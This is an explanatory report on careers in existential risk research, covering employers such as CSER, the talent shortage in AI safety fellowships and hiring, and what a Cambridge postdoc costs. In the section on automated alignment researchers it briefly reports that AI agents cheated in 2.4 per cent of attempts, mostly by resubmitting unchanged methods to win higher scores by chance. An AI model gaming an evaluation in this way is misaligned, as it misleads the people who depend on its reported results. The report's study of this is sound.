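# Academic research careers in existential risk: postdoctoral funding, talent shortages and recruitment

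## Who employs researchers on existential risk

Existential risk research is the study of how humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential, and of what could prevent either outcome. The field is small and young. Its researchers come from philosophy, economics, biology, climate science, computer science, law and international relations, and work for university centres, independent nonprofits, AI companies and government institutes. AI safety, which covers research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, is now the largest part of this labour market. Most university posts in the field last a few years and depend on a grant.

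### What the field studies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that would either destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Wikipedia, *Nick Bostrom*). The definition therefore includes some futures that people survive, such as the permanent global collapse and long-lasting global dictatorship mentioned in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025). A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, such as the death of a large fraction of all people, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, though probably not an existential one.

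In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, by contrast, the U.S. Congress limited existential risk to human extinction, which excludes a permanent dictatorship. The act's definitions, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, extend global catastrophic risk to events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies as examples.

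Experts disagree about which of these dangers could end humanity. In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health named 17 leading threats and found "extinction potential" in two, nuclear war and the misuse of AI, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. *AI could possibly end humanity*, by Broad and Metz, quotes the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who worries far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI escaping.

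The dispute has limited importance for job seekers because employers recruit for catastrophic risks generally. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge has the narrower term in its name, but its master's and doctoral courses are called "Global Risk and Resilience", and one of its 2026 vacancies was for work on environmental damage. A candidate who searches only for "existential risk" may miss relevant posts.

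Published research gives some idea of who works on existential risk. Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, for documents containing either "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437, grouped them by shared references, and discarded the unrelated groups. The ten remaining clusters included AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, food security and the field's philosophical foundations. Output rose from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. These figures are rough because some of the documents mention the terms only in passing, and the search missed relevant work that uses neither. Even so, a mostly philosophical discussion clearly broadened into more specific subjects, with a distinct body of work on food security from 2015.

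The same review found that a small set of authors, mostly in the United States and Britain, wrote much of this literature, and it recommended new conferences and perhaps new journals. For now, most researchers have to build their reputations in an older discipline. A climate modeller who studies harvests after a nuclear war, for example, will probably need the respect of other climate modellers to get a permanent job.

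Employers tend to hire by topic and accept several disciplines. In *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026), the University of Cambridge asked applicants for an environmental post to have a doctorate in a technical field, such as economics, anthropology, engineering or climate science. An older call from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*, was open to people from law, public policy, international relations, computer science and economics. It also accepted equivalent research experience in government, industry or a nonprofit in place of a doctorate.

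### How the main centres began

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with an initial term of three years. It brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. It closed in April 2024 after a long conflict with its faculty.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed in 2012, founded by the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They announced it before they had premises or long-term funding, as FHI staff explained in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Price asked FHI to help with joint grant applications, the first of which went to the European Research Council. The first postdocs, researchers on temporary posts after a doctorate, started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. In 2016 CSER helped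 launch a sister centre in Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million in funding over ten years.

Meanwhile AI safety grew outside the universities. In its closing account of its history, the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised academic centres now pursue topics that once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department". The institute had reason to be generous about its own influence, and AI safety would surely have grown without it as AI improved, but its list of employers is accurate.

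People still enter the field from unexpected disciplines. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced a move into AI safety. In September he began setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined its scientific advisory panel, although Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he is not an expert and does not share Tsimerman's level of concern. Gowers thinks that mathematicians' training suits them to the problem and that more of them should consider working on it.

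### The four kinds of employer

**University centres** employ researchers on academic contracts and expect them to publish. CSER is the main surviving example from the field's first decade. In September 2026 its parent body at Cambridge, the Institute for Technology and Humanity, still listed it as one of three research centres, alongside the Leverhulme centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. CSER was also expanding its teaching, and that month Cambridge opened applications for a doctorate in Global Risk and Resilience that starts in October 2027.

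**Independent nonprofits** are funded mainly by donations and grants. They can choose their own job titles, raise money and hire staff without a faculty's consent. The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in San Francisco in 2022, combines research with advocacy and support for newcomers to the field. The AI Futures Project makes forecasts about advanced AI. Both were active in late 2026. Nonprofits also work on other risks. Jehn, who led the literature review, works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how people could eat after a global catastrophe. Several of Jehn's co-authors were at CSER, so nonprofit and university researchers can easily collaborate, at least on a paper.

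**AI companies** hire people to make their own systems safer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have safety teams. Their researchers can study systems that outsiders cannot fully inspect, but they work for firms that are building the technology they worry about. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, saying that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who remained at the company, agreed and put the chance of such an outcome within ten years at more than 10 per cent, as reported in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*.

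**Government institutes** are the newest of the four. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was still testing advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities in 2026. Other governments obtain research without employing many researchers. The 2022 American act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and to report to Congress every ten years. A research centre that the RAND Corporation runs for the Department of Homeland Security published an assessment in 2024. A report required only once a decade creates work for contractors but probably few permanent posts.

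### Academic ranks and the shortage of permanent posts

An academic career normally starts with a doctorate, which takes three or four years in Britain and often longer in the United States. Some people first work as research assistants, a rank that does not usually require a doctorate. A postdoc follows the doctorate, and at Cambridge the usual title is research associate. The university sometimes advertises a single job that can be filled at either rank. *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026), its April 2026 advertisement for a CSER post ending on 31 July 2029, listed a separate pay band for each.

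A senior research associate has more experience and independence, and may lead projects or supervise others. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a staff list from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, includes Freya Jephcott and John Burden at this rank. The promotion brings higher standing, but the salary usually still comes from grants. The posts above it combine research with teaching. In Britain, these are assistant professor (called lecturer at many universities), associate professor and professor, the ranks at which academics normally get a permanent contract after probation.

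A research centre without its own teaching department has few permanent contracts to offer because it depends on grants, which end. A permanent appointment may commit a university to thirty years of salary, which it pays from recurring income, chiefly tuition fees and public funding. Departments with many students have the strongest claim on that income. If a centre made a permanent appointment on a three-year grant, another part of the university would have to pay the salary from the fourth year on. Interest from an endowment can pay a salary indefinitely, but it takes a large gift to fund even one professor.

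Founders of centres have often already held a secure post elsewhere. Price, for example, held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge when CSER began. A postdoc who joins such a centre works under senior people whose jobs do not depend on it, and cannot assume that the centre has a similarly secure job to offer.

CSER has since tried to remedy this by teaching. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024) advertised two four-year posts to design and run a master's course in Global Risk and Resilience, with a first intake planned for October 2025. *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, with a closing date in February 2026, advertised a further post, funded for three years "in the first instance". The university's *Teaching Associate* advertised another fixed-term post on the course. None of the assistant professorships promised a permanent post or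 a route to one, though many academics would expect that from the title. This is probably because a new course must recruit students for several years before a university will treat their fees as dependable income. Although teaching gave the centre another source of income, the 2024 recruits also had to seek outside money, mainly as principal investigators, the people who lead a grant and answer for it.

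### Grants and fellowships

Because money and job security are so closely tied, a candidate needs to know what kind of money stands behind a post.

A project grant pays for a specific piece of research, and the grant-holder hires staff to do it. For example, the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment is funding CSER's environmental research associate post until 30 September 2028.

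Core funding is money that a centre can spend on any of its work, including salaries between grants or an administrator no project would pay for. Funders are less willing to give it because they cannot say in advance what it will buy. The Leverhulme centre's £10 million was close to core funding, because the Leverhulme Trust was backing a whole centre for a decade.

A personal fellowship goes to a named researcher, who takes it to a university or other host institution, which legally employs them and administers the grant. Bostrom held a British Academy fellowship at Oxford from 2002 to 2005, just before founding FHI. These fellows generally pursue their own research plan, whereas a postdoc on a project grant has to carry out someone else's.

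In a training fellowship, newcomers do research under a mentor for weeks or months. The fellowship may come with a stipend and can lead to a job, but it is not a postdoc, and many participants have no doctorate. These fellowships are most common in AI safety.

"Fellow" has other meanings too. Alexandru Marcoci, an assistant professor at CSER, was previously a UKRI Policy Fellow, which meant working inside a British government department (CSaP, *Dr Alexandru Marcoci*). UKRI is the United Kingdom's main public research funder. Many Cambridge academics are also fellows of a college, which is legally separate from the university and appoints its own staff. A college fellowship may involve teaching undergraduates and is often held alongside a university job. Someone who calls themselves a research fellow may therefore have a five-year salary or be taking a ten-week course. An advertisement usually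 makes clear which kind of fellowship it offers if it names the legal employer, the end date and whether applicants need a doctorate.

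## Judging whether qualified researchers are scarce

A talent shortage exists when too few people are both qualified and available for the posts employers want to fill, at the pay they offer. If a centre cannot find an eminent epidemiologist for a two-year contract on a junior salary, the terms it offers may be the reason, so the failure is weak evidence that epidemiologists are scarce. Most of the evidence on shortages in existential risk research concerns AI safety, and much of it comes from interviews with employers, who know about their own vacancies but not the whole market.

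### What to count

Four numbers help show whether qualified researchers are scarce: how many people apply for each post, how many of them the employer would have been willing to hire, how many posts stay unfilled at the pay offered, and how many senior people can supervise a newcomer. The number of applicants is the easiest to obtain but the least informative.

Suppose a climate centre has money for three researchers and receives 300 applications. Only four applicants could do the work, and two of them accept jobs elsewhere. One post stays empty, so the centre has a shortage despite attracting 100 applicants per post. Now suppose an AI centre with the same money and number of applications finds 20 people it would gladly hire, but its only senior researcher has time to supervise two, so it also leaves a post empty. Higher pay might solve the climate centre's problem, but the AI centre needs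 another senior researcher, and more applicants wouldn't help it.

The number of suitable applicants depends on the employer's standard, which outsiders can rarely check. Vacancies are easier to count, but the count omits posts that employers never advertised because they expected no good applicants, and it includes posts they kept open out of caution. Rising pay and longer-lasting vacancies would also suggest scarcity, but employers in this field seldom publish how long their posts stay open. Supervision is the hardest to measure, because the number of juniors a senior researcher has doesn't show how well each one is supervised.

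### How applicants can be plentiful and candidates scarce

Applicant numbers are high partly because the same people apply to many programmes. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant to several programmes reported spending 22 hours on one application, and advised others to polish their answers to it because most fellowships ask similar questions. If the same 100 people apply to ten programmes with ten places each, every programme will have an acceptance rate of 10 per cent, even though there are enough places for everyone.

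Many applicants also fall short of what the employer wants. The best figures come from MATS, a nonprofit that runs a ten-week research fellowship in AI safety. MATS trains fellows rather than employing them, but its mentors choose them much as a team leader chooses staff. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers 2,203 applicants for the summer 2026 programme. Mentors considered 804 and ranked 189 as people they might take. MATS offered places to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

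| Research track | Applied | Ranked by mentors | Offered a place | Applicants per offer | Ranked candidates per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 2,203 | 189 | 126 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 | 107 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 75 | 36 | 19.1 | 2.1 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 30 | 17 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 25 | 20 | 18.7 | 1.3 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 14 | 6 | 46.2 | 2.3 |

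There were more than 17 applicants for every offer, but only three ranked candidates for every two offers. The rows for individual tracks are less reliable than the totals because applicants could choose several tracks, so someone counted under theory may have received an offer for empirical work.

The figure of 189 probably undercounts capable people. MATS rejected 1,187 applicants based on scores from a language model, partly to leave mentors a manageable number of applications to read. Mentors therefore never saw most applications, and some of those might have impressed them.

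Employers have similar experiences. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post, which was not a research job. Recruiters describe CVs that match the advertisement too closely to be genuine, and applicants who cannot discuss the experience they have listed. However, one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. These accounts come from 25 interviews, only seven of them with people on the hiring side. If 20 good candidates per round were normal for research posts, it would be hard to argue that researchers are scarce.

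### What employers have reported

The most useful interviews are the 23 that MATS conducted with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. One person, John Teichman, conducted and analysed all the interviews. Most concerned technical AI safety, and fewer concerned governance, which covers laws, institutions and policy. MATS presented the results as a synthesis of impressions and gave no count of vacancies or of how many interviewees held each view.

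Their main complaint was a lack of senior people to supervise others. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well, even if there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, usually those with experience. At some larger organisations, senior staff could have taken on more people, but internal headcount limits prevented it.

In governance, interviewees most often reported a shortage of people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know how agencies differ or how a legislature makes decisions, and MATS concluded that they could not learn much of this from reading. Governance posts can also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or residence in a capital city, so a shortage in Washington may persist even when good candidates in London are unemployed.

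BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs introductory courses on AI risk, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers wanted people who cared about AI risk and could lead work independently, and they would accept a strong record in another field in place of years in AI safety. They acknowledged that the salaries they offered could not compete with those of large technology companies. BlueDot did not publish the number of unfilled posts.

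Both organisations have an interest in the answer. BlueDot's article ends by recommending its own course, and MATS raises money to train researchers. But MATS's main finding is more believable because it is somewhat inconvenient for MATS. Employers who cannot absorb juniors have less use for a programme that trains them.

A review of published material from April 2026 reached much the same view. It found many routes into the field for young technical researchers, too few experienced people to guide them, and a particular lack of research managers, who run projects and look after staff but need not be the best scientists. However, the reviewer relied heavily on MATS's publications, so the agreement is weak confirmation. The review also found almost no recent public information on hiring by policy organisations.

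Employers' preferences change quickly. In 31 interviews that MATS conducted in early 2024, most organisations wanted "iterators", who run experiments quickly within an established line of research. Few wanted "connectors", who devise new lines of research. Employers still preferred iterators at the end of 2025, but MATS reported that most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. A doctorate takes longer than that, so a student would be unwise to choose a subject based on such interviews.

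The 2024 interviews also show how easily the number of people an organisation wants can be mistaken for its number of vacancies. According to one of the MATS researchers, interviewees would say they wanted 50 more iterators and ten people to manage them, but an organisation with 15 staff cannot have 60 open posts. Surveys of leaders in effective altruism, the movement that supplied many of the field's early staff and donors, have a related problem. In 2024 these leaders named leadership and strategy as the most valuable skills to recruit, but a skill can be valuable even if no one has the money or space to hire another person who has it.

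### Comparing fellows with jobs

A September 2025 count put the staff of AI safety organisations at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with two half-time employees counted as one. About 620 worked on technical research and 490 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. A 2022 estimate by the same person was 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff.

The person who made the count used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated from their websites how many staff worked on AI safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought that the figure of ten technical staff there should have been about 18. Another, at Cambridge's Leverhulme centre, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on risks from advanced AI. The published table also lists Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another.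 The largest group left out is probably people who work on AI safety in ordinary university departments or companies without using the label, so the true workforce may be much larger than 1,100.

Training has expanded even faster than employment. An April 2026 estimate put the number of people who would finish AI safety fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500. Many programmes reportedly accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, although that figure comes from then-unpublished research. Some programmes report slightly higher rates. Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts about 3 per cent and gives a range of 1 to 5 per cent for similar programmes. MATS accepted 33 per cent in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, and offered places to 5.7 per cent in summer 2026.

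The number of fellows trained each year, 2,000 or more, is best compared with the number of posts that open in a year rather than with the 1,100 existing jobs. The headcount grew by about 700 between 2022 and 2025, an average of about 230 a year and an annual growth rate of about 40 per cent. If growth in 2026 falls between that average and that rate, it would add 230 to 440 jobs. If a tenth of existing staff also left and needed replacing, which is a guess, employers would fill about 340 to 550 posts, and there would be roughly four to seven fellows for each. If the headcount missed half the field, there would be two to four.

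Even this ratio does not give a fellow's chance of getting a job, partly because some people are counted more than once. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles of people from nine advanced fellowships and found that 21.5 per cent had done at least one other fellowship. Many fellows are students who return to their degrees, and others take part alongside a job. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, took about 300 people in one round in late 2025, around three times as many as MATS. A part-time project and ten weeks of full-time research do not prepare people equally well for employment.

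Programmes differ so much that *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) arranges them in stages, from introductory courses to highly competitive research fellowships. Someone leaving an early stage may need another year of training before applying for jobs. Many of the openings counted in the ratio are for managers, administrators or senior researchers, and people who never did a fellowship also compete for them. The numbers support only the conclusion that fellows probably far outnumber the junior research posts open to them.

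The April 2026 review found that many programmes, including at least a few in governance, accepted fewer people than they had room for. Perhaps too few applicants were good enough, or the selectors were too strict or lacked the time to recognise the good ones. Other programmes turn away suitable applicants for lack of room. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* calls these people "near misses", and MATS's waiting list suggests that there are a reasonable number of them. They might fill the empty places at other programmes, but organisers rarely pass applicants on directly.

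### Why employers turn capable people away

The usual explanation is that there are too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones well. MATS's interviewees said this was a limit even where money was available. In April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, called managers its most important hire and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. A MATS researcher estimated that year that one more manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. If so, a single missing manager could explain why several good junior researchers were rejected.

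But the supply of mentors also depends partly on the standards of whoever selects them. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022 and only 27 per cent of those who offered for its winter 2026 programme. Plenty of people are evidently willing to supervise, but MATS either judged most of them less suitable or had no room for them, and the acceptance rate alone does not show which.

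Employers may demand too much. One experienced professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, and others encountered employers who openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. Such caution leaves posts vacant even when good candidates are plentiful. Some cases support it, though. One employer found that applicants with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. To find out whether the standard is too high, an employer would have to hire some people who fall just below it and compare their work after a year with that of people who met it. None of the interviewers had such a comparison.

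People also disagree about what the standard should be. MATS's leadership says that its fellows have improved steadily, citing mentors' ratings, jobs obtained and scores on a programming test. One employer in the field replied that the typical fellow had become worse, and that half of the fellows could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. MATS rejected that description. Both could be partly right if fellows have become better programmers but less interested in catastrophic risk. In that case, an AI company that needs people to run experiments would see plenty of qualified candidates, while a small nonprofit would see a shortage.

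Low pay must explain some vacancies, since BlueDot's interviewees said they could not match the salaries at large technology companies. A nonprofit that doubled its salaries would presumably attract more experienced engineers, though many might come from other AI safety organisations, leaving vacancies there. Pay cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic could afford high salaries in 2024 and still found managers hard to recruit. University centres have less freedom to raise salaries than nonprofits or Anthropic, because their pay usually follows a common scale.

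Employers may also be choosing not to train juniors, even though they could. A small organisation that spends a year teaching someone bears the full cost and may then lose them to an AI company, which gets much of the benefit. Each employer would therefore rather hire people trained elsewhere. Fellowships partly solve this by having donors pay for the training. For autumn 2026, MATS offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 over ten weeks, plus housing and meals. Ten weeks is enough for a first project, but probably not for a beginner to learn to work without supervision.

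The lack of supervisors is probably the main obstacle for junior technical researchers at small organisations. However, the case for this explanation comes from employers, who may find it easier to say that they have no time to train people than that they are too cautious or pay too little. A funder could test it by paying for research managers at several organisations. If mentoring is the real limit, these organisations should soon hire people they had previously rejected. If they keep the managers and still hire nobody junior, their standards or budgets are the more likely cause.

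### Whether AI research systems reduce the need for juniors

AI systems can now do much of the work that employers used to give to junior researchers in AI safety. MATS's interviewees expected this to raise the standard for newcomers. Some teams at AI companies were already moving towards agents that build entire software features, and experienced engineers used these tools much better than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They expected to value "research taste" more, meaning the ability to choose promising problems and judge what is worth trying.

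Experiments published since then support the forecast about junior work and cast doubt on the idea that taste will remain a human speciality. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with whatever a user believes. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score on several standard tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

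For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck.

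A second comparison in the same study is more relevant to hiring. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well. Junior researchers often contribute by suggesting a sensible first approach to a known problem, and here that made no measurable difference. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human participants received $150 an hour.

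Humans had already done an important part of the work by choosing the faults and the tests that measured them. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research, where no test shows whether an idea has worked, and that stronger human researchers with more time might have done better. Someone also has to check the agents, since the study's monitoring found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

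In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure skill at designing experiments separately from programming skill. They tested 24 human experts and 20 AI models on eight problems in AI development, with at least two experts on each problem. Participants chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments for everyone. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The problems came with clear scores and quick feedback, which probably favours AI, but designing experiments is the kind of skill a postdoc would hope to be hired for.

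AI does worse at deciding what to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human and 50 per cent for guessing. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals lower than papers that humans published in 2026, especially on their chance of success. The comparison favours the human papers, because researchers mostly publish projects that worked.

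Demand for people who only carry out other people's experiments will probably fall in technical AI safety, and fairly soon. The effect on the shortage of supervisors is harder to predict, because AI agents could free senior researchers from routine work or take up their time with results to check. Researchers have traditionally acquired judgement by running experiments, including many that failed, so if employers stop hiring beginners, they may have fewer experienced people to choose from in ten years. These are inferences from tests of AI systems, and none of the four studies examined whether an employer had hired fewer people.

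### Risks other than AI

There is very little comparable evidence for biosecurity, nuclear war and climate catastrophe. The 2025 headcount covered only AI safety, and the interviews by MATS and BlueDot concerned AI safety employers. MATS added a biosecurity track to its autumn 2026 fellowship, which suggests that its organisers see a need for training there, but this doesn't show how many jobs are vacant. CSER's 2015 remarks on its applicants describe one hiring round more than a decade ago.

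Unlike AI safety, climate science, epidemiology and international relations are established disciplines that already train many people to doctoral level, so many people are likely to have the basic skills. A centre that wants to study crop failure after a nuclear war can recruit an agricultural modeller who knows nothing about existential risk and teach them the rest. Fewer people may be willing to spend three years on a subject that does little for their standing in their own discipline. The pool may be smaller still in biosecurity if a post requires access to sensitive information.

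AI's effect on junior posts is also likely to vary by field. The experiments with automated researchers depended on rapid feedback from a computer. Climate modellers can get some feedback of this kind, but researchers who interview officials about nuclear command cannot.

General existential risk research, which asks how the dangers compare or what we owe to future generations, may have too few posts for its candidates. The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute removed one of their main employers, and most of the growth since then has been in AI safety. A philosopher in this area may compete with many others for every job while a neighbouring AI group searches for months for a research manager. Without counts of suitable applicants and unfilled posts, this is only a plausible guess. A centre could improve on it by recording, for each post, how many applicants it would have hired, how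 many refused its offer and why.

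## Paying for a postdoctoral post

A centre that hires a postdoctoral researcher has to pay tax and pension contributions as well as a salary, and the university counts a share of its own running costs towards the post. In Britain that share is usually the largest part of the cost, and charities seldom pay it. A donor can therefore offer what seems enough to fund the whole post and still leave the university to pay most of the cost.

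### What one researcher costs

Employing a full-time research associate at Cambridge for three years would cost about £161,400. In its 2026 advertisement for a CSER post, the University of Cambridge offered £37,694 to £46,049 a year, so £42,000 is a reasonable average. The employer also pays national insurance (a tax on wages) and a pension contribution. The University of Oxford (2026) publishes the total cost of employing someone beside each salary, and for postdocs the total is about 28 per cent higher than the salary. Cambridge's costs should be close to this because the two universities use the same pension scheme. On a £42,000 salary, the contributions add about £11,800 a year.

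Universities call these direct costs, because they arise from the project itself. They then add overheads for things such as buildings, libraries, payroll, computing and administrative staff. According to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding Research Financials in the Arts, Humanities and Social Sciences* (2024), the overheads for one full-time, office-based researcher were £87,339 in 2023–24. The charge is the same for a postdoc as for a professor. Three years of overheads therefore come to £262,000, which brings the total for the post to £423,400, excluding travel and the supervisor's time.

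That estimate is probably low, because Cambridge updates its rates every February and they rose by a third between 2019 and 2023–24. Many other universities are cheaper. The rates for 2025–26 in UKRI's *Funding assurance programme* suggest overheads of roughly £65,000 a year towards the lower end of the British range and £81,000 towards the upper end.

The funder's rules determine how much of this the university has to pay. The table applies the usual rules at Cambridge to the example.

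| Type of funder | What it pays for | Funder's payment | Left for the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research council | 80% of the full cost | £338,700 | £84,700 |
| Private donor | Direct costs plus 30% | £209,800 | £213,600 |
| European Commission | Direct costs plus 25% | £201,800 | £221,600 |
| Charity that refuses overheads | Direct costs only | £161,400 | £262,000 |

A charity that refuses to pay overheads thus covers 62 per cent of the cost. The government makes up part of the difference through a fund for universities that do charity-funded research. In 2024 Cambridge received about 18 per cent of its eligible charity income from this fund, which would be £29,000 in this example. Cambridge's allocation is falling, from £32 million in 2022–23 to £26.1 million in 2026–27, according to Research England's *2026 to 2027 grant data tables*. Grants from American foundations may not count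 towards it.

The £262,000 is an average, and hiring one more philosopher would not raise Cambridge's spending by that much. The university works out the rate by dividing the whole cost of supporting research among its researchers and research students, and includes a 10 per cent margin for future investment. One extra postdoc doesn't require another library, but if Cambridge accepted every grant on this reasoning, the grants would not pay for the library it already has. In 2024 its research office told staff that the university was losing 15 per cent on its research as a whole.

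Departments have their own reason to prefer some funders. The University of Cambridge's *Briefing note* explains that overhead money from a research council first fills the 20 per cent gap in direct costs. The central university keeps 80 per cent of the rest and the department gets 20 per cent, which in the example would be about £35,000 over three years. (The note's own example gives a department £63,834 from a similar grant, but it mistakenly counts the entire grant as overhead money. The correct figure is about £32,500.) Since August 2025 the central university, whose budget is in deficit, has also taken a 5 per cent levy on the department's share, according to the University of Cambridge's *Annex 1*.

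A charity that pays only direct costs gives the department no overhead money. If a funder will not cover even the direct costs, the department has to make up the shortfall, and its head decides whether the application should go ahead. A centre's director therefore needs allies in the department before approaching an unusual donor.

### Project grants

An established academic normally applies for a project grant and agrees the research question with the funder before advertising for staff. CSER's first large project, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, worked this way. The Templeton World Charity Foundation awarded the grant to Huw Price, and it ran from October 2015 to September 2018. CSER used it to advertise for an academic project manager and three researchers. It had already chosen the researchers' subjects, which were how to evaluate extreme risks, whether the culture of science is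 suited to managing them, and how to encourage responsible innovation. In the previous round, CSER had let applicants propose their own projects.

Recruitment uses up part of a grant's term. CSER wanted its new staff to start in January 2016, three months into the award, or soon afterwards. A three-year grant could therefore pay each of them for at most two years and nine months, unless the foundation agreed to extend it.

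The Templeton World Charity Foundation did fund a successor, *A Science of Global Risk*, awarding $1,606,435 for work led by Martin Rees from December 2019 to November 2022. The new project began 14 months after the first award ended, so anyone funded only by Templeton would have needed another source of income in between. The subject had also changed, to forecasting, practical policy proposals and building a community of people who would use the research. Although the foundation regarded the first project as a successful pilot, a philosopher hired to think about the value of future generations would not have been an obvious choice for the second.

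Public grants can take a centre further from its usual subject. CSER is a partner in Evidence Exchange, a scheme led by another Cambridge centre to help civil servants and other public employees find and use academic research. The scheme began on 1 February 2026, according to Cambridge Network's *New national network 'Evidence Exchange' to enable civil and public servants*. The Economic and Social Research Council, part of UKRI, is paying £3.75 million for it. Seven universities share the money, which Swansea University (2026) says covers three and a half years, so an equal split would give each only about £150,000 a year.

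CSER is using its share to pay for the research post that it advertised in April 2026. The postdoc will do some research but also run workshops and training, mainly for local authorities. Applicants needed experience of working with outside organisations and enthusiasm for reducing global catastrophic risk, but expertise in risk, resilience or emerging technology was only "desirable".

The post is relevant to CSER's purpose, since local authorities have to prepare for floods, pandemics and power cuts. But a researcher who wants to write about human extinction would probably have less time for it in this post than on the Templeton project. The centre gains a member of staff, contacts in government and, if the usual research council terms apply, a contribution to overheads. If it accepts many such grants, however, its funders may end up choosing its research subjects.

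The post advertised in the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) ends on 31 July 2029, when the grant does. The money is available until then "in the first instance", so an extension is possible but not guaranteed. The university also listed an ability to help with grant applications as desirable, and the successful candidate may well spend part of the third year helping to raise money for a fourth.

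### Gifts to a whole centre

A centre's director usually has to persuade donors to give core funding, and then decides how to spend it. The director can hire a postdoc to work on a subject no funder has asked for, or let a promising applicant choose the research question.

CSER obtained a broad grant for 2019–2024 from the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that supports research at Cambridge, and other donors added matching funds. In *Fundraising Success*, CSER's directors, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes, called this the point at which CSER stopped being a "start-up" and became an established centre. Some optimism was natural, since they were thanking their donors. The list of donors is a better guide to the centre's position. It includes nine organisations and one individual, among them the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which draws mainly on the wealth of CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn. With that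 many donors, the centre could survive the loss of any one of them, but someone had to write to them all, report to them and ask them for more money.

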